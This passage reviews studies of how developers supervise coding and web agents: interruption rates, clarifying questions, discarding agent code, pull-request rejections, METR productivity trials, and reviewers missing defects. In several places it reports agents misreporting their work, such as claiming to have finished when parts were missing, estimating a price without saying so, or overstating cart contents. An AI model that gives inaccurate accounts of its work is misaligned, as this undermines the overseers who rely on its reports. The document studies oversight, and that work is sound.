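New users of Claude Code, with around 10 sessions, interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Experienced users also more often let the agent work without asking permission. Full automatic approval rose from about 20 percent of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 percent among those with 750.

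Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, which would account for both trends. A new user can refuse a request to install the mail library, so they don't need to interrupt. A user who has turned on automatic approval has to stop the agent instead. If this is right, experienced users may object to just as many actions as new users, but at a different moment.

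Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. In its data, people interrupt more often as tasks become more complex. Researchers would need to compare new and experienced users on tasks of similar difficulty to separate the two explanations.

The users probably differ too. Anthropic included only accounts created after September 19, 2025, and published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Many people with 10 sessions will never use the tool that much. Those who do may have interrupted more often from the start. Following the same people over time would show whether experience changed their behavior.

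Heavy users may also have longer turns. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that Claude does more work per instruction when the person knows more about the subject. Longer turns leave more time for an interruption. If a developer stops the agent an average of once per 20 minutes of work, they would interrupt about 4 percent of 45-second turns and 7 percent of 90-second turns, without watching any more closely.

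Less checking could also lead to more interruptions because errors get further before anyone notices them. With automatic approval, the agent could install the mail library and write half the feature before the developer stops it. Without it, the developer would still have intervened once, but earlier and with less work to undo. Researchers could test this by recording how much unwanted work the agent had done before each interruption. Anthropic's data on why users interrupt doesn't help here because it isn't broken down by experience.

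By contrast, Anthropic's own employees intervened less over time, with the average falling from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session between August and December 2025. Better models may explain the drop, and a rate per session isn't directly comparable with a rate per turn, but the drop suggests that people don't necessarily intervene more as they gain experience.

Active monitoring probably explains part of the rise. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Experienced users also interrupt more often, so they probably don't simply leave the agent alone. But even they let about 91 percent of turns run without interruption, and Anthropic has no measure of how many of those turns they watched or how many problems they missed.

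### When developers want the agent to check in

Wu and colleagues also asked their 203 respondents why they intervened. The three most common reasons all concerned how well the agent's work matched what the developer wanted.

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
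| It changed more than the developer had requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

One respondent wrote, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". The new mail library could fall under any of the first three reasons, depending on whether the developer sees it as a misunderstanding, a poor choice or an unnecessary change.

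Developers also said when they wanted the agent to pause and consult them. Sixty-five percent wanted this before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent when instructions were ambiguous. Their wishes partly matched their reasons for intervening:

- Among developers who intervened over misunderstood tasks, 66 percent wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40 percent of the others.
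- Among those who intervened because the agent changed too much, 59 percent wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34 percent.
- Among those who intervened because the agent used too much time or money, 63 percent wanted it to check in when it exceeded expectations, compared with 20 percent.

Wu and colleagues' explanation is that past trouble with an agent shapes when a developer wants to be consulted. Some of this pattern could instead come from people who tick many boxes in every list. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because only 14 of the 70 combinations of reasons and check-ins showed a statistically significant link, and none of the 14 involved risky commands.

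These wishes may be hard to satisfy, because an agent has to recognize that instructions are ambiguous before it can check in about them. "Add password reset by email" might look clear to an agent that hasn't found the existing mail service.

### Asking or proceeding on a guess

Developers spend time answering the agent's questions and fixing its wrong guesses. As a simple rule, the agent should ask when the probability of a wrong guess, multiplied by the time needed to fix it, is greater than the time needed to answer the question.

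Suppose the agent has a 30 percent chance of choosing the wrong mail service, and replacing it would take an hour. Guessing would waste 18 minutes on average, so asking is worthwhile even if it takes the developer 10 minutes. The agent might have a 50 percent chance of guessing the wrong expiry time, but fixing that takes one minute. Guessing would waste 30 seconds on average, so the agent should choose a reasonable time and continue. These numbers are invented, and they assume the developer notices the wrong guess. The case for asking is stronger if the developer might overlook the wrong mail service and lose track of failed deliveries.

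The time a developer loses to a question from the agent also depends on what the developer is doing. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research on how long developers took to recover from on-screen interruptions: 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes, and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security tasks. Developers should lose much less time if they are already watching the agent work, but may lose the full amount if they have delegated the password reset in order to fix something else.

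It helps for the agent to ask questions early, while the developer is still thinking about the request. *SWE-Clar* (2026) studied agents building new software from a client's incomplete requirements. It compared asking all the questions before coding with being able to keep asking during the work. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the agent asked first, and seven succeeded only when it could keep asking. With a second model, the figures were 29 and three.

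The agents that asked first also got more accurate information about the requirements, possibly because new answers during the work repeatedly changed the agent's earlier understanding and decisions. But some questions arise only once the work has begun. If the shop's mail service returns an error halfway through the job, the agent couldn't have asked in advance whether to repair the connection or use another service. When a late answer changes an assumption, *SWE-Clar* suggests that the agent update its record of the requirements, its plan and its tests.

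Agents also have to choose the right questions. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* describes Claude Code as asking clarifying questions only sporadically. According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while others waste the developer's time by asking about things the request already settles.

*CONTRA* describes a method that generates many questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With a limit of five questions, it identified the necessary ones better than three other methods did, for all four agents tested. The filter would keep a question about the expiry time, because a link that lasts 15 minutes behaves differently from one that lasts an hour. It might discard the question about the mail service, since the customer receives the same email either way. Even a well-timed question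 may not help if it keeps the user's mistaken framing, as agents' questions often did in *BASIS*.

### Predicting what a user will object to

An agent could avoid some corrections if it could predict them. Researchers have begun to study this by replaying recorded sessions with new agents and a language model in place of the user. They can't resend the user's original messages because those may not fit what the new agent does. For example, a complaint about a mail library makes no sense if the new agent used the existing service.

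In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 109 tasks from real sessions between users and agents. A simulated user draws on the original user's later messages and speaks only when the work of the agent being tested calls for a response. Stronger agents generally completed more of the work and needed fewer corrections, so the amount of pushback depends on the agent as well as the person.

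*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tried to capture the reasons behind users' messages. Language models extracted from each recording what the user wanted, what they would accept, and what led them to raise or drop a request. For the password reset, the simulated user might want a working email, accept it only if it goes through the existing service, and mention the expiry time only after seeing the message.

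The researchers used 89 sessions in which the user objected to at least one of the agent's actions. They replayed each session with one agent told to repeat those actions and another told to avoid them. If the simulation is realistic, the agent that avoids them should do more of what the user wanted with fewer messages.

Each replay's score is the share of goals met multiplied by (messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1), not counting the opening request. For example, if an agent meets 80 percent of the goals and the real user sent five messages, the score is 0.8 × 6/3 = 1.6 when the simulated user sends two messages and 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.6 when it sends seven.

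The agent that avoided the unwanted actions won 66.3 percent of these comparisons, counting ties as half a win, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. With three other kinds of simulated user, including the one from *SWE-Together*, it won between 50.6 and 55.6 percent, never significantly different from chance. Modelling the user's reasons therefore seems to help, although even this simulated user often failed to favor the agent that avoided the unwanted actions.

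The simulated user's individual replies were also only moderately accurate. A language model rated how closely they matched the real user's replies in content and style, and the average was 53.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell to 44.9 when the simulated user had to write three replies in a row. In 52.2 percent of replays, it asked for work the real user had never requested, such as another round of checks, and in 21.3 percent it left out a request that still applied.

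People recognized themselves in the replies more often than one would expect from these scores. Sixteen users of coding agents reviewed simulations built from their own sessions and marked 49 percent of the replies as sounding like them, 38 percent as partly like them and 13 percent as unlike them. Three users said the simulated user kept insisting on something they would have dropped.

All these predictions rely on hindsight, because each simulation was built from a recording of the session it replays. An agent starting the password reset has no record of what the developer will say later. Earlier sessions with the same developer might reveal some lasting preferences, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether objections in one session predict those in another.

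The simulation also assumes that the user accepted anything they didn't object to, and that the simulated user reads every action and its result, though real users may skim. If the shop's developer overlooked the mail library in the recorded session, the simulated user would treat it as acceptable, and training an agent to avoid pushback would not discourage it from installing the library.

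## When people discard the agent's approach

Correcting an agent makes sense only while the corrections have a good chance of working. If the shop's developer has told the agent three times that the reset email doesn't arrive, and it still doesn't, they may do better to discard what the agent has built. They can do this in four ways.

| Act | What the person gives up | In the password reset |
|---|---|---|
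| Restarting with a new request | The conversation so far | The developer opens a new session and begins by naming the existing mail service |
| Reverting the changes | The agent's code | The developer undoes the edits that brought in the new library |
| Finishing by hand | The agent's further help with the task | The developer writes the call to the mail service themselves |
| Rejecting a pull request | A completed proposal | A colleague declines to merge the feature because it adds a second mail system |

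Starting a new session doesn't necessarily change the files, so the agent may find an unwanted library in the code and keep using it. Reverting only the files can leave the failed attempts in the conversation, where they still influence the model. A developer who wants a completely different approach may have to revert the files and start a new session.

People probably decide whether to take over or message the agent partly by which is easier. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, developers took over most often when the agent had done more than they asked, in 13.3 percent of those cases versus 5.5 percent overall. The researchers think this is because clicking an undo button is easier than explaining in a message which changes to remove.

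### When taking over is cheaper

A simple calculation, offered as an illustration and not a result from any study, shows when taking over is faster than continuing to correct the agent. Suppose each correction takes *c* minutes and independently succeeds with probability *q*. The developer will need 1/*q* attempts on average, which take *c*/*q* minutes. If doing the work by hand takes *t* minutes, taking over is faster on average when *t* is less than *c*/*q*.

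The time *c* includes writing the message, waiting for the agent and checking the result. Checking matters because the agent's own report may be wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 percent of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

With *c* = 6 and *t* = 20, the decision depends on the chance of success:

| Chance that a correction works (*q*) | Expected cost of continuing | Cheaper choice |
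|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 minutes | Continue |
| 0.3 | 20 minutes | Equal |
| 0.25 | 24 minutes | Take over |

The formula doesn't include time already spent, so a developer who has spent an hour on the reset email faces the same choice as one who has spent five minutes, if *c*, *q* and *t* are the same for both.

But *q* usually falls after each failed correction, because the failure is evidence that the agent can't solve the problem. Suppose corrections work 70 percent of the time on half of all problems and 10 percent of the time on the other half, and the developer can't tell which kind they have. The first correction has a 40 percent chance of working. If it fails, the problem is probably of the harder kind, and the next correction has a 25 percent chance. After a second failure, the chance drops to 16 percent.

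With these numbers, the developer should try once and then take over if that fails. This takes 18 minutes on average, including the 20 minutes of manual work needed in 60 percent of cases. Correcting the agent until it succeeds would take about 34 minutes on average, because each of the harder problems would take an hour. Putting the initial 40 percent into the formula gives only 15 minutes, which is too optimistic because it ignores that a problem is more likely to be a hard one after a failed attempt.

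Failed attempts can also make later ones worse. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) found that language models' ability to fix their own code fell rapidly, and roughly exponentially, as attempts accumulated. In one of the least successful sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected in SWE-chat, for example, the agent repeatedly changed the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections, without checking its assumptions.

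New information can raise *q* again. If the developer finds out that the mail service rejects messages without a sender address, telling the agent this is much more likely to help than repeating "Still nothing".

The time *t* also depends on the person. An expert might connect the mail service in 20 minutes, while someone who has never read the shop's code could need a day. For the second person, the realistic choice is often between another correction and a restart.

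### Restarting a session

*The Debugging Decay Index* tests what it calls a fresh start, which clears the conversation and gives the model only the original problem. This is meant to make the model stop refining a failing solution and look for another. The model still gets six attempts in total, counting those before and after the restart.

A restart is riskier for a developer because the original request may be incomplete. If the developer sends "Add password reset by email" again, they lose everything they have since explained about the mail service and the expiry time, unless they add those details to the new request. The agent may also forget the details if the developer stays in the old session. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3 percent of their episodes to agents that lost track of earlier constraints or decisions.

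Restarting appears to be common. Wu and colleagues found that 37 percent of developers often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and that 25 percent often lost progress when the agent's context unexpectedly reset.

The 37 percent is a share of developers, so it doesn't measure what share of sessions end this way. It also doesn't measure how often developers abandoned the agent's approach, because someone may restart when the conversation is cluttered and then ask the new session to continue with the same plan and code.

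### How much of the agent's code survives

Baumann and colleagues measured how much agent-written code developers committed. They replayed every edit in order, marked each line the agent had added, and compared the result with the committed code. In the September 2026 version of SWE-chat, 59.4 percent of the agent's lines remained in the committed code.

| What happened to the agent's lines | All sessions measured | Person and agent both wrote committed code | Agent wrote nearly all committed code |
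|---|---|---|---|
| Survived into the commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| The agent rewrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| A person overwrote them | about 3% | about 3% | about 2% |
| A person deleted them | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

The first release, in April 2026, gave a survival figure of 44.3 percent. Agents may have improved, but the sample also grew, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85 to 69 percent.

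The measurement leaves out some of the clearest cases of discarded work, because sessions that developers abandoned entirely may never reach SWE-chat. The table also excludes sessions in which the person wrote all the committed code, and these could include sessions where the person threw away the agent's attempt. The researchers could unambiguously match lines to commits in only 47.7 percent of sessions.

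Missing sessions could make agents look considerably more successful than they are. A language model rated the recorded sessions for success, and the average was 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 58.6 if abandoned sessions missing from the data made up 20 percent of all sessions and each scored zero.

Deleted code isn't always wasted, though. To find out why the reset email doesn't arrive, the agent might write a short script that sends a test message, which the developer deletes after using it to find the problem. A rough first version of the reset page can also help the developer decide what they want, even if none of it remains. The reasons for the agent's rewriting vary too. Baumann and colleagues say it typically happens when a user asks for a different implementation, which could be because the agent made a mistake or because the user changed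 their mind.

Some deleted code might also return in another form, which a line-by-line comparison would miss. This seems uncommon. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 had no counterpart in the commit, four reappeared with few changes, and four resembled part of the committed code.

Survival also doesn't show that the code was good. If nobody notices the new mail library, all of its lines survive. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the higher survival rate in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything may reflect less scrutiny. Those sessions cost a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when the person and the agent both contributed.

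### Why projects turn down agents' pull requests

In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The merge rate was 71.5 percent overall and ranged from 43.0 percent for Copilot to 82.6 percent for Codex. It was highest for documentation changes (84 percent) and lowest for performance improvements (55 percent).

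The researchers then drew a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible, and assigned each a main reason.

| Main reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Nobody meaningfully reviewed it | 228 |
| Another pull request already did the same work | 142 |
| It failed automated builds or tests | 99 |
| The project didn't want the feature | 24 |
| The implementation was incorrect | 19 |
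| The implementation was incomplete | 15 |
| It contained only setup or test material | 13 |
| The agent didn't follow the reviewer's instructions | 9 |
| The description misunderstood the task | 7 |
| Licensing problems | 4 |
| It targeted the wrong branch | 2 |

Only 59 of the 562 pull requests were unwanted, incorrect, based on a misunderstanding or contrary to a reviewer's instructions. These are the categories closest to a disagreement over the agent's approach. The true share could be higher, because a developer who dislikes an approach can close the pull request without commenting, and the researchers would then count it as unreviewed.

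The duplicates are also hard to interpret. In one case, a maintainer closed a pull request because another had combined all the related changes, so the work may well have survived. A developer could also ask an agent to try the password reset twice, then keep the better version. Repository data would show one rejection, even though the developer got what they wanted.

Ehsani and colleagues balanced the sample across the five agents, so it doesn't reflect how many pull requests each agent makes. After refining their categories, two researchers agreed well on the first 100 cases (0.91 on a scale corrected for chance), but each then labelled another 250 alone.

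Other studies also suggest that a rejection often has little to do with the quality of the agent's work:

- *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found an observable failure by the agent in 35.7 percent of 353 rejections. Another 31.2 percent had other causes, and 33.1 percent had no clear cause.
- *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback from reviewers in 67.9 percent of the rejections it examined. Some of the pull requests were only experiments, and the agent Devin had automatically withdrawn some of its own after a period of inactivity.
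- *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributed 4.4 percent of rejections to a poor approach or poor code.

In the last study, projects merged 475 of 567 agent pull requests (84 percent) and 516 of 567 human ones (91 percent), so some rejection is normal even without an agent.

Even so, a rejected pull request can waste time. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects rejected 46.4 percent of the fixes proposed by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude, some because they were low priority. The paper recommends choosing tasks more carefully so that agents don't produce fixes that nobody needs. A better correction can't recover the time spent on an unneeded fix, because the mistake was delegating the task.

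### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Counts of discarded code don't show how much time people lost. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measured time directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Their results are now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much.

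Sixteen developers listed real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19 percent longer (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

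Developers in one study accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's outputs in Cursor. Otherwise, they either tried another prompt or gave up and reverted the changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then reverted everything and wrote the solution by hand.

Developers also spent time on the code they accepted. All of them said they had to modify the AI's code, and 56 percent often made major changes. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The acceptance rate isn't comparable with SWE-chat's survival figure, because a developer can accept an output in the editor and delete half of its lines before committing.

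Becker and colleagues consider the AI's low reliability one of five likely causes of the slowdown. Another is the developers' long experience with their projects, so the result is a poor estimate for someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code.

### What changed in the follow-up

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial.

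| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero change. METR still thinks AI probably saved these developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what the developers said in interviews. It considers the data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement, because people increasingly avoided working without AI.

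Some developers declined to take part in METR's study because they would have had to do about half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25 percent overall. If the developer leaves four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the measured saving can be only about 8 percent.

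Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they dropped the longest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time AI saved. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated a speedup of about 20 percent using assumptions about the missing tasks and developers that deliberately favored AI. It presents this figure as a way to explore the selection problem, not as a best guess.

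Time became harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. This also affects the decision to keep correcting the agent. If a correction takes the agent ten minutes but the developer only two, the developer can reasonably persist for longer than if each correction took ten minutes of their own time.

### Whether misjudged savings keep people with a failing approach

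Developers in the first trial could stop using AI whenever they wanted. Becker and colleagues suggest that the developers may have overused it because they mistakenly believed it helped. By the earlier calculation, a developer who believes *q* is 0.5 when it is really 0.25 will expect to spend 12 minutes on corrections but will spend 24 on average. Doing the work by hand would take 20 minutes.

This is plausible, but the trial doesn't establish it. The researchers randomized access to AI, not what developers believed about it, and didn't test what would have happened if someone had stopped after a particular failed attempt. A developer could also be wrong about the average saving over several weeks and still recognize when one task is going badly, as the man who gave up after an hour eventually did.

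The developers' time forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They could tell long tasks from short ones but were wrong about the difference AI would make. If the same is true partway through a task, they may judge *t* fairly well but underestimate the time further corrections will take.

People may also persist for reasons unrelated to the expected saving. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a paper on language models, reviews decades of research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to continue with a failing course of action after investing in it. People are more likely to persist if they feel responsible for the original choice or believe the work is nearly finished. A developer who spent half an hour on a plan with the agent could easily feel both. Others may knowingly accept a slower result because correcting an agent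 takes less effort than writing code. Some of Becker's participants found working with AI less effortful.

None of these studies directly tests whether people stick with a failing approach because they misjudge how much time it saves. Surveys are unlikely to settle this, since METR (2026) notes in a later survey that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. A better test would randomly assign developers to continue, restart or finish by hand after two failed corrections, to show which choice saves time. To test the role of beliefs, researchers could let developers choose, but show half of them how long the failed corrections had taken and how often a third attempt succeeds on similar tasks. If those developers gave up on the agent sooner and finished faster, misjudgment was probably keeping the others with it too long.

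## Why reviewers miss errors in long plans, action records and diffs

People can only correct or discard work that they recognize as wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes left defects in code that passed automated checks. Participants fixed 39 percent of these defects. When they missed one, they were usually confident that the code met every requirement. They had usually checked the code in some way, but the check didn't reveal the defect.

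### How researchers measure overtrust

If the shop's developer approves the password reset without opening the diff, that alone doesn't show overtrust (relying on the agent more than its reliability justifies). Overtrust also depends partly on whether the code was right. Similarly, a 95 percent approval rate could mean that developers are careless or that 95 percent of the agent's changes are good.

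*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Researchers can therefore measure overtrust only in tasks where they know the correct answer. They also have to include correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

Accepting one wrong result doesn't prove that a reviewer overtrusts the agent, even when the correct answer is known. A developer who skips a check on an agent that is right 99 times in 100 may have been unlucky. The evidence of overtrust is stronger if reviewers often accept wrong work and feel as sure about it as they do about correct work.

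In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. Participants recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases.

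One function returned the numbers common to two lists, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the incorrect assertion gave it as [1, 1]. Only 10 percent of participants noticed the error, while 92 percent recognized the correct assertion for the same function. Across all the functions, participants took an average of 123 seconds to identify a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake.

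### Hidden defects and confident reviewers

Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted output without checking it closely. Some had done so deliberately, because the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. One said it was "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. But another said they might not realize they were doing it when they were really busy. A third started paying attention again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

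In the experiment, each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with the agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, it left a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could move on, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

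Participants readily identified the visible failures. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
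| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's bill | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed it.

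The billing task shows how someone can check code and still miss an error. The code had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored both refunds and cancelled charges. A participant might rerun the supplied example and see the expected total, ask the agent to check its work and get a reassuring answer, and test a cancelled charge, which the code handles correctly. They would then hand over the code with the error still in it. Testing a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero but the code returns $50.

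The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight because people can be busy checking without learning anything useful. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough participants said they were. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading code or running examples. Effective oversight is whether they fixed the defect. Behavioral oversight was common, and in 65 of the 71 cases participants did at least one check beyond the required one. They still missed 43 defects.

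| How far the participant got | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible problem that wasn't the defect | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness indicated whether they had fixed the defect better than their confidence did. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. However, participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. They also spent longer on tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), but that includes the time spent making the repair.

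The 39 percent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent across the six tasks. The setting could also have made participants more or less careful than they are at work. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth much effort. But two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than they usually have at work. They were also new to the code, while the shop's developer might think of refunds immediately because a customer complained about one last month.

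### Attention after the plan

Reviewers may also have stopped paying attention by the time the code is ready. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), four software engineers each used the coding agent Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. A sample of four is enough to show that a pattern can occur, but too small to show how common it is.

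All four participants were most engaged during planning. They worked out what the request meant, and three carefully read the plan or the conversation that led to it. Once the agent began writing and running code, two looked away from the screen until the agent produced a result or a question. Another said of a long stretch of output, "I'm not reading all of that." At the end, they mostly checked whether the Excel file looked right.

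Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. The researchers call this a greedy strategy, in which people choose the easiest check that seems to confirm success and look deeper only if it fails. One engineer did look deeper, noticed inconsistencies in the output, and gave the agent clearer instructions until it produced the right file.

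The study doesn't measure overtrust, because the researchers didn't plant errors for the engineers to find. People can also review a script well and forget how many functions it has. The engineers may have been more engaged early on partly because the researchers had supplied the request, and the engineers had to understand it before they could begin. Still, the pattern would be a problem for the password reset, because the plan doesn't name the new mail library and the developer would be reading most carefully before the library appeared.

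### Errors in long action records

Web-browsing agents leave records that are just as hard to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies using Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

The first appears to use the same sessions as the usability study by Mozannar and colleagues, in which people ordered a pizza, collected tuna recipes and priced aquarium passes. Participants could read the agent's steps, comments and screenshots, but many found them long and repetitive. Among completed attempts, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve aquarium prices.

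In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. In the pizza task, one participant read in the record that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

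| Display | What it contained | Right judgments when the answer was wrong | Right judgments when the answer was correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

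Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process made sense. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." This may explain why the flowchart did worst, since a sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one of them out badly. But each display had its own set of only three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

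The final study compared the original record with a new display built around the specification. The new display marked each requirement with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant parts of the record. Twelve new participants judged two correct and two incorrect answers with each display.

| | Original record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments | 73% | 77% |
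| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more right judgments out of 48. Both came from correct answers, which participants wrongly rejected twice with the original record and never with the new display. The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display didn't help them catch more errors. When they missed one, they were more confident with the new display than with the original record.

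There are several possible reasons. The researchers wrote the new display's content from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the requirement got a green check mark, which a reader could easily mistake for independent confirmation. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. They could use the web with both displays, so some did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

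The study had only 12 participants, so even the time saving is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the time taken to identify wrong answers included the possibility of no effect. The interval for how confident participants were in answers they wrongly accepted only narrowly excluded that possibility.

### What causes the misses and which remedies help

The new mail library could escape a reviewer for five different reasons.

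| Cause | How it could hide the library |
|---|---|
| Volume | Its name is on one line of a diff that covers 15 files |
| Plausible wording | The summary says that the agent "integrated email delivery" |
| Unfamiliar code | The reviewer doesn't know that the shop already has a mail service |
| A check that can't expose the fault | The test email arrives whichever library sends it |
| Reliance on passing tests | The tests pass, so the reviewer never opens the diff |

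**Volume.** Shorter displays reduce reading, but Grunde-McLaughlin's results suggest that they don't necessarily help people catch more errors. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes an agent that instead keeps the full diff and ranks its regions by how much they need human attention. The evaluation, on 298 diffs, tested among other things whether the chosen regions matched those where real reviewers had been active. A good match wouldn't show that the tool helps reviewers catch more defects, since past reviewers may have overlooked the same lines as the agent.

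**Plausible wording.** Explanations didn't help the programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. Those that left out part of what an assertion required led to significantly worse judgments than exact ones did. These incomplete explanations also raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. A summary that describes the reset email but omits the library has the same kind of gap.

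Asking reviewers questions has worked better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before deciding whether to accept a draft, participants answered short questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, considered what would happen if a key step changed, did both, or did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining the two exercises didn't improve on this, and participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful even though they worked less well.

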